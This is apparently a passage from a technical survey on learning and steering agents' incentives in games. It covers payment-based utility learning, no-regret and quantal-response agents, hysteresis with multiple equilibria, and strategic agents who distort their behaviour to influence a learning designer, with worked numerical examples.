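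As in the two-firm game, the responses show only how an agent compares its own actions, not how others' actions affect it. The designer could therefore learn how to steer the hunters to either equilibrium, but not which one they prefer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, ask how many rounds it takes to learn every such comparison to accuracy ε. The first version of the paper considered agents who use iterated dominance. They rule out any action that is worse than another whatever the others do, then repeat this reasoning, knowing that everyone else has done the same. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, paying an agent 2 for one action rules out its other actions. The designer can therefore fix what everyone else does and run a binary search over payments to the remaining agent, who plays a best response in every round.

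The total number of rounds is of order nM log(1/ε). A game with two agents and two actions each has four comparisons to learn, and seven rounds are enough to find each to within 0.01, for a total of 28 rounds.

No method can do much better, because describing the game to accuracy ε takes about nM log(1/ε) bits. In each round, the designer observes only a combination of actions, which carries at most log M bits.

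The simple search fails for no-regret agents because past payments still influence them. Suppose driving has been worth 0.5 more than the bus for 1,000 rounds, and the city then raises its payment until the bus is worth 0.1 more. A commuter who compares running totals still has driving 500 ahead when the payment rises, so they keep driving for another 5,000 rounds. If the city checked before then, it would wrongly conclude that the payment was too low.

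For a single agent, Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating the interaction as a contest in which the designer tries to minimize the agent's total reward. The payments for the agent's m actions must add up to m. In each round, the designer lowers the payment for the action the agent took and raises the others to restore the total. With 20,000 rounds and two actions, each payment changes by 0.005 per round. If the commuter drives, the payment for driving falls and the payment for the bus rises until the commuter switches to the bus, and then the changes reverse. Over time the average payments approach 0.85 for driving and 1.15 for the bus, and the difference of 0.3 is the commuter's preference for driving.

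The method works because the designer can do no better than make all actions equally attractive, and because the average play of two no-regret learners in such a contest approaches its equilibrium. The designer can therefore learn from play averaged over many rounds, even if no single round is in equilibrium. If the agent's regret is at most C√T, the method takes on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds.

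To measure one agent's utilities when there are several agents, the designer pays the others 2 to play fixed actions. It also sends each agent a private signal, which either gives the action to take or indicates that the designer is measuring that agent's utilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that an agent has low regret for each signal separately, so what it learned while following instructions doesn't distort the measurement. The number of rounds is then polynomial in M and C, divided by ε².

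No-regret agents are harder to learn from than agents who apply iterated dominance. An agent whose regret bound allows it to lose ε a round can behave as if its utilities differed by that amount, and the designer can't detect this. Learning therefore takes at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. For C = 1 and an accuracy of 0.01, this is at least 2,500 rounds, compared with 28 for the two-action game under iterated dominance.

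Measuring utilities is also expensive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues construct games in which the total payment has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They add an agent who can switch the game off and prefers to, so the designer must pay that agent every round to keep the others playing.

### Starting each test afresh

In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) make binary search work on no-regret agents by giving each test a new context, a label that the agents see. They assume that an agent learns separately in each context, so with each new label the agent starts learning from scratch.

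Each step of the search tests two payments, a quarter and three quarters of the way along the range that must contain the threshold. For a range from 0 to 1 and C = 1, the designer offers 0.25 for 256 rounds in one context and 0.75 for 256 rounds in another. A payment is probably above the threshold if the agent takes the action in at least three quarters of the rounds, and probably below it if the agent does so in at most a quarter. Anything in between is inconclusive. The two payments are half a range apart, so at least one is always far enough from the threshold for its test to succeed. For example, a threshold of 0.3 could make the test at 0.25 inconclusive, but the test at 0.75 would still succeed.

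The designer leaves a margin for the agent's regret, so the designer learns from the test at 0.75 only that the threshold is below 0.83. Each step shrinks the range of possible thresholds by at least a sixth with one agent, and by at least a tenth with several. Each time the range halves, the next tests take four times as long, so the last few tests take up most of the rounds.

The total number of rounds is of order Mn³C²/ε² for n agents. This bound grows linearly in M, while the bound for the earlier method includes higher powers of M. But the constants are large. For one agent with C = 1, the last pair of tests alone can take about 5 million rounds if the final range must be 0.01 wide.

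The method also needs many more labels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use one more signal than an agent has actions, whereas here every test needs new contexts. Software agents could be built to start afresh each time, but commuters would probably remember last month's payments even if the city gave this month's scheme a new name.

### Steering with unknown utilities

A designer can learn the game first and then steer the agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues let the designer maximise its own utility minus what it pays, so payments no longer have to vanish if they are worth their cost. The designer privately recommends an action to each agent and promises payments for following the recommendation. The most it can achieve is the value of the best such scheme in which no agent gains by disobeying. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that, against some no-regret agents, no designer can exceed this value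 in the long run, even if it knows the game.

The method first learns the utilities to accuracy ε and calculates the best scheme for the estimated game. It then adds a little more than 2ε to each promised payment, in case the estimates are wrong. The average result falls short of the best value by an amount that shrinks like T^(−1/4).

Yorulmaz and Başar do the same for games with several moves when the designer sees only the moves that agents make, which Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left as an open problem. The method alternates between learning and steering. Over T rounds, the directness gap and the designer's shortfall shrink like T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, but average payments shrink only like T^(−1/8). At that rate, reducing the payment bound tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds.

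All the bounds for learning a whole game grow with M, which is 59,049 for ten agents with three actions each. By the counting argument, this growth is unavoidable if utilities can take any form. Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave open whether a designer could steer agents without learning the whole game, which would matter most in large games.

### When the designer can only recommend

Some designers can't pay agents but can recommend actions and see whether agents follow them, as a navigation app does with routes. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a designer can learn. In each round, the designer announces a probability distribution over combinations of actions, draws a combination from it, and privately tells each agent which action to take. Each agent infers from its own recommendation what the others have probably been told,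 assumes they will comply, and decides whether to comply too.

A distribution over recommended actions is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying its recommendation. If the designer has misjudged the utilities, some agents will disobey, and the others will have responded to actions those agents did not take. The designer therefore usually does not observe an equilibrium.

Without payments, the designer can't measure how strongly agents prefer one action to another. In the stag hunt, it could recommend hare and vary the announced chance that the other hunter will be told to hunt stag. A hunter would start to disobey when that chance passed three quarters. The designer could then infer that the loss from hunting stag alone is three times the gain from joining a stag hunt. But the gain and loss could be 1 and 3 or 0.1 and 0.3, so the designer wouldn't know how large a payment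 to promise if it later had money to spend.

How much the designer can learn also depends on how agents choose. Alanqary and colleagues compare two models:

- Under best response, an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility.
- Under quantal response, an agent may take any action that is at least as good as the recommended one, and is more likely to take one that offers a larger gain.

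Perfectly rational agents reveal less about their utilities than agents who follow quantal response. Suppose an agent's best action is A when the probability of some event is below 0.3, B when it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and C when it is above 0.7. The agent's best responses reveal these two boundaries, but not the probability at which A and C are equally good, because B is better than both there. That probability could be 0.4 or 0.5, and the agent's utilities would be different in each case. Under quantal response, an agent who is recommended A will sometimes choose C if C is at least as good as A, so the designer can search for the lowest probability at which this happens.

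Alanqary and colleagues prove that quantal responses identify each agent's comparisons between its own actions, except for their overall scale. This holds when the utilities have no special coincidences and no action is weakly dominated, meaning that no action has an alternative that is always at least as good and sometimes better. Best responses leave a larger set of possible games, which the paper describes geometrically.

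To learn the utilities under quantal response, the designer first finds which of two actions an agent prefers for each combination of the others' actions. It then announces mixtures of two such combinations and uses binary search to find the mixture at which the agent is indifferent. This takes on the order of nmM log(1/ε) distributions, where m is the largest number of actions any agent has.

The number of rounds is higher because an agent chooses at random, so the designer has to repeat each distribution until it is confident that an action it has not seen is really absent. The bound on repetitions grows exponentially with the product of the agent's rationality, β, and the largest difference in utility. With three actions and 99% confidence, the bound is about 2,000 if this product is 5 and about 300,000 if it is 10.

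A designer that only wants agents to comply doesn't need to identify their utilities. Alanqary and colleagues define regret as the total amount that agents gain by disobeying, and give a method whose regret is of order nM log T under both models. The designer keeps track of the set of utilities that fit what it has seen, guesses a point near the centre of that set, and recommends a correlated equilibrium of the guessed game. If everyone complies, it keeps the same equilibrium. If an agent disobeys, the action it chose must have been at least as good for it as the recommended one. This rules out part of the set, much as a missed traffic target does in the ellipsoid search for tolls.

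This kind of regret measures compliance, not welfare. A designer that always recommended hare in the stag hunt would have no regret, although each hunter would earn 3 instead of 4.

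## Several equilibria, changing games and agents who plan ahead

Most of the methods so far treat the settled outcome as a fixed function of the current incentive, so a designer who tries an incentive once can expect the same outcome from it later. This stops being true if the agents have several equilibria, if their costs change, or if they adjust their behaviour because they know the designer is learning from it.

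### Outcomes that depend on history

If the crowding coefficient in the two-firm game is 3 instead of 1, the untaxed game has three equilibria: (0.6, 0.6), (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). Under gradient play, the firms reach (0.6, 0.6) only if they start with exactly equal use. If one firm starts slightly higher, the difference grows until the other stops using the facility.

Suppose firm 1 has the facility to itself, and the designer would rather firm 2 had it because firm 2 pollutes less. At (1.5, 0), firm 2's marginal cost is 1.5, so a subsidy of 1 per unit has no effect. With a subsidy of 2, firm 2 starts using the facility and crowds out firm 1. Firm 2 would then like to use 2.5 units, but each firm can use at most 2, so the firms settle at (0, 2), the only equilibrium under that subsidy. When the designer withdraws the subsidy, firm 2 reduces its use to 1.5, but firm 1 stays out. This lasting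 effect of a temporary subsidy is called hysteresis.

If the firms take steps of 0.1, the subsidy has to last 15 rounds. After 14 rounds, firm 1 is still ahead, at 0.85 to 0.75, and would recover if the subsidy ended then.

The designer now has two conflicting records for a subsidy of zero, (1.5, 0) from before and (0, 1.5) from after. UECB can't handle this because it assumes that each scheme has a single equilibrium.

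Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, find the same effect among players who usually, but not always, choose the better action. A tax on a share of a player's payoff shrinks the differences between its options, so the player chooses more randomly. A regulator can move the players to an equilibrium that is better for all of them by gradually raising such taxes and then removing them. In an example from *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017), one player initially chooses a certain action 5% of the time. The regulator keeps the other player's tax at 50% and raises the first player's tax from zero to 80%, which leaves only one equilibrium. After the first player's tax returns to zero, that player chooses the action 99.7% of the time.

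On some paths, one player loses at first. Wolpert and colleagues suggest compensating that player with a bond that everyone repays once the gains arrive. They also warn that when a good equilibrium is close to disappearing, a small disturbance can push the players to a worse one, and restoring the old conditions won't bring them back. This is a particular risk for perturbation methods, because every trial incentive is a small disturbance.

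*Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) assumes that agents stay at an old equilibrium as long as it remains an equilibrium. It argues that banning or replacing the old option often works better than changing prices. In its example, two players each earn 3 if both use an old technology and 5 if both use a new one, while a player who adopts the new one alone earns 1. But a large enough price change also works in this example. A subsidy of 1.9 for the new technology has no effect, while any subsidy above 2 makes it the better choice whatever the other player does. Once both have switched, the designer can end the subsidy.

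### Choosing among incentives with several equilibria

A cautious designer can score each incentive by its worst equilibrium. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria*, show that this can be very costly if agents reach an equilibrium at random. Their example has three incentives, each with three equally likely equilibria. With numbers filled in, the designer's payoffs are:

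| Incentive | Payoffs at the three equilibria | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0, −9 | −9 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8.7, 8.7, −0.3 | −0.3 | 5.7 |

A designer who plans for the best equilibrium chooses A, and one who plans for the worst chooses B. Both earn 0 on average, whereas choosing C would earn 5.7. Scaling up the payoffs can make this loss arbitrarily large.

Scoring by the worst case still makes sense for a designer who can't tolerate any loss or has no idea which equilibrium is likely. But this scoring requires the designer to know every equilibrium possible under each incentive, and experiments reveal only the one the agents happen to reach.

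Wang and colleagues maximise the average payoff instead, by following its slope. For a designer who minimises a social cost Φ, the slope of the average is

d/dp E[Φ(x)] = E[∇Φ(x) · v(x, p)],

where the average is over the equilibria the agents might reach, and v describes how the distribution of equilibria moves when p changes. The designer can sample one equilibrium, calculate the term inside the brackets, and use it as an unbiased estimate of the slope. In simulations of subsidies, security patrols and cyber insurance, this gave the leader a significantly higher payoff than existing methods.

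Suppose the firms with strong crowding are equally likely to settle at (1.5, 0) or (0, 1.5). A tax of 0.1 on firm 1 moves the first equilibrium to (1.45, 0), which lowers firm 1's average use from 0.75 to 0.725. If the tax also reduces the probability of that equilibrium to 48%, firm 1's average use falls to 0.696. The flow v captures only the shift in the equilibrium's position, because it can't carry probability between two isolated equilibria.

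The designer generally needs the agents' cost functions to calculate v, so the method suits planning with a model better than learning from outcomes. Repeating an incentive in the same population wouldn't reveal the average either, since the firms would stay at the equilibrium they had already reached. The designer would need many separate populations, such as towns that introduce the same toll independently.

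A third option is to choose incentives that leave only one equilibrium. In the game with strong crowding, a flat charge of 0.5 per unit makes the target (0.5, 0.5) an equilibrium. But (1.25, 0) and (0, 1.25) are also equilibria, and almost any starting point leads to one of those two. A total charge of x² − 0.5x for using x units also has a marginal rate of 0.5 at the target, but its rate rises with use. Each firm's marginal cost, including the charge, is then 4 times its own use plus 3 times the other's, minus 3.5. This makes the game strongly monotone, and the target is its only equilibrium. At the target, each firm's total charge is zero.

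The designer needs to know that the crowding coefficient is below 4, since otherwise this charge wouldn't be steep enough. The designer must also keep the charge permanently, because (0.5, 0.5) isn't an equilibrium without it. A temporary incentive is enough only if the desired outcome is stable without the incentive, as in the subsidy example or the stag hunt.

### When agents can follow a moving equilibrium

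Even if each incentive has a single equilibrium, that equilibrium moves when the agents' costs change. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games*, give the example of a daily auction for advertising space on a website, where the value of the space depends on that day's traffic. They prove that if a changing game approaches a strictly monotone game (a slightly weaker condition than strongly monotone), agents who follow a form of gradient play with suitably shrinking step sizes converge to the equilibrium of that limiting game.

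If the game never stops changing, the agents can only try to stay close to the current equilibrium x\*ₜ. Mertikopoulos and Staudigl (2021), in *Equilibrium tracking and convergence in dynamic games*, measure how far it moves in total:

V(T) = Σₜ ‖x\*ₜ₊₁ − x\*ₜ‖, summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

If every game in the sequence is strongly monotone and V(T) grows more slowly than T at a known rate, agents can choose step sizes that bring their average squared distance from the current equilibrium to zero. When V(T) is of order Tʳ and agents get noisy but unbiased observations of their marginal payoffs, the sum of the squared distances is at most of order T^((2+r)/3). If agents see only their own payoffs, the bound is T^((4+r)/5). For r = ½, a million rounds and constants of 1, the average squared distance is at most 0.1 with marginal payoff observations and about 0.25 with payoffs alone.

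The original two-firm game shows why the equilibrium's movement has to slow to zero for the gap between the firms and the equilibrium to close completely. Suppose both firms value use a little more each round, so that their equilibrium rises by 0.01 per round. If they use a step size of 0.1, they close 30% of the gap each round and end up trailing the equilibrium by a constant 0.033.

A designer's own changes to the incentives count towards V(T) as well, which is another reason to keep them small.

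### What the designer still has to learn

The tracking result implies that observed behaviour will usually be close to the current equilibrium. It does not model a designer, who would still have to find out which incentive is now best.

Suppose the designer of the original two-firm game has learned the correct tax of 1.5 and stopped experimenting. If the constant in the firms' marginal costs then changes from 3 to 3.6, each firm uses 0.7, and the social cost is 0.08 in every round until the designer raises the tax to 2.1. A designer with response feedback can see that use is too high, but one with value feedback has to experiment again to learn whether to raise or lower the tax.

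Shrinking step sizes make this worse. If the designer follows the social gradient with steps of k^(−0.9) and the change happens after a million rounds, halving the error takes nearly 300,000 more rounds. A constant step would reduce the error much faster, but noise would keep the tax fluctuating. RAID has a related problem because it weights old and new responses equally, so it estimates a mixture of the old and new costs.

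Some guarantees hold even when the designer's environment changes. Zhang and colleagues prove one for countries sharing polluted lakes. The pollution level can change from season to season, since the planner observes it at the start of each season and recalculates the payments. But the countries' preferences never change, which is why the planner can safely shrink its perturbations. If preferences kept drifting, the designer would probably have to keep experimenting at a constant rate, and the loss from experimenting would grow in proportion to T. Wager and Xu's guarantee also allows demand to change, but it compares the designer's results with those of the best fixed payment, not the best payment for each day.

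Behaviour can also change because the agents are still learning. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a leader and a follower who each explore for a while and then commit to the action that looked best. If the leader stops exploring first, it has collected its data while the follower was trying all its actions equally often. The leader may then commit to a bad action, and in some games both agents have regret proportional to T.

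### Agents who try to influence the designer

An agent who knows that the designer is learning can give up some benefit now to get better incentives later. Suppose a single firm that uses x units has cost x² − 3x + px, where p is the tax per unit, and the designer wants it to use 0.5 units. The designer knows the form of the cost but not the coefficient 3. It charges no tax in period 1, assumes that the firm's use x₁ is its best choice, and infers that the coefficient is 2x₁. In period 2, it sets the tax to 2x₁ − 1, which would lead a firm with that coefficient to use 0.5 units.

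If the firm gives period 2 half the weight of period 1, it minimises

x₁² − 3x₁ − ½(2 − x₁)²,

where (2 − x₁)² is its period 2 benefit after responding to the tax as well as it can. The minimum is at x₁ = 1:

| | Short-sighted firm | Firm that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Use in period 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cost in period 1 | −2.25 | −2 |
| Tax in period 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Use in period 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost in period 2 | −0.25 | −1 |
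| Total, with period 2 at half weight | −2.375 | −2.5 |

The firm makes itself look easier to steer by using less than it wants in period 1. This lowers its current payoff by 0.25 and raises its later payoff by 0.75, which it values at 0.375 now. The designer misses its target by 0.5. The firm gains from some distortion however little it cares about the future, because a small distortion d reduces its current payoff by only d² but lowers the next tax by 2d.

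Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how much damage this can do over T rounds. A leader estimates one follower's private type from noisy observations of its actions. The follower can distort its actions as long as the expected sum of the squared distortions stays within a budget C_T. The leader's worst-case regret is then of order

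max{log T, min{C_T, T}}.

With no distortion, the leader's regret is only the usual log T due to noise. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret. A simple averaging rule achieves this rate without knowing the budget. No learning rule can improve on it, because a leader who could accurately tell two similar types apart would give one of them a reason to imitate the other.

Distortion can occasionally help the leader. In one example, a crude learning rule estimates the follower's type at only 46% of its true value on average. The follower wants the leader to overestimate the type, so a small distortion raises the estimate to 48%, which lowers average regret from 0.1461 to 0.1457 per round. A larger distortion budget raises regret to 0.1546. The tiny benefit comes from reducing a bias that a better learning rule wouldn't have.

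### Making the agent wait

The designer can make distortion less worthwhile by delaying its use of new data. Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, build a learning method on this idea for a designer who faces one agent. In each round:

1. The agent privately learns its type, which is drawn at random from a finite list.
2. The designer announces how it will respond to each type the agent might report.
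3. The agent reports a type, truthfully or not, and the designer responds.
4. The agent takes a hidden action, which affects both sides' rewards.

The designer sees the reported type, the outcome and its own reward, but never the agent's true type, action or reward. It doesn't know either side's reward function. The agent knows all of this and also knows the designer's algorithm. It values a reward k rounds from now at γᵏ times its size, where γ is below 1 and unknown to the designer.

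If the designer ignores each observation for the next ℓ rounds, the agent's lying can only affect rewards after that. With rewards between −B and B, the agent will therefore give up at most 2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ) in the current round to influence the designer. For B = 1, bringing this bound below 0.01 takes a delay of 73 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 986 if γ is 0.99. In the two-period example, if the designer waited five periods before using its observation to set a tax for one period, the firm would use 1.48 units at first instead of 1.

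During the delay, the designer repeats its last announcement or responds at random. It learns the agent's preferences from the reported types, using a form of binary search that needs few observations. It then considers only announcements that give the agent a clear reason to tell the truth even if the estimated preferences are slightly wrong, and chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of the designer's reward.

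Wu and colleagues prove that the regret, measured against what the best fixed announcement would earn from a short-sighted agent, is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The result requires every type to have a positive probability and preferences that differ from those of every other type. The theorem doesn't cover several agents who need time to settle, in which case the designer would have to allow for both delay and convergence time.

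Delay also works only if the agent is less patient than the designer. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) studies a designer who decides what information to reveal to a receiver with unknown beliefs. If the receiver values future rewards as much as present ones, no learning algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. That setting has no payments, but the same difficulty is likely to affect a tax authority facing a large firm that will still be operating decades from now.

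Software that acts for people can hide such planning. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who tell a learning program their costs and let it play for them. In one example, two firms each have a production cost of 0.5 per unit. If both report this cost truthfully, each earns 1/36. If one firm instead reports 0.375, its program produces more, the rival's program cuts back, and the firm earns 1/32. When both firms report strategically, each reports 0.4 and earns only 1/50.

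A designer that estimated costs from the settled outcome would find 0.4 instead of 0.5. It could still calculate taxes that reach a target, as long as the firms didn't change their reports in response. But delaying the use of new data wouldn't reveal the true costs, because the firms are trying to influence each other, not the designer.

### Ignoring the incentives that learning creates

*Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learner can do badly if it trusts strategic reports. A platform chooses one of K items to recommend in each round. Each item belongs to a seller who privately knows how relevant it is to the current user, can misreport this, and wants the item chosen as often as possible. If the platform always recommends the item with the best report, every seller exaggerates until all the items look equally good. The platform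 then does no better than choosing at random, so unless random choice would do well, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T in every equilibrium among the sellers. This happens even if the platform knows exactly how an item's features determine its value. Standard algorithms for this kind of bandit problem also fail, including one designed to withstand false data.

The remedy is to remove a seller permanently if the total it reports for its items is clearly higher than the total the platform observes. The platform allows for noise, so over 10,000 rounds, a seller whose item it has chosen 100 times can have a reported total about 61 above the observed total before being removed. Regret over T rounds then grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, in every equilibrium.

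This is only indirect evidence about incentive design. The sellers are the options the platform chooses between, they compete to be chosen, and there are no payments. Sellers lose nothing by exaggerating unless the platform punishes it, whereas the firm in the two-period example must give up some of its own benefit to mislead the designer. The platform can also compare a seller's reports with the rewards it later receives. A designer who learns only from behaviour usually has no such check, because a firm that holds back looks the same as one with higher costs. The designer may also be unable to punish agents by excluding them, since a road authority, for example, could hardly ban a driver for taking an unexpected route.
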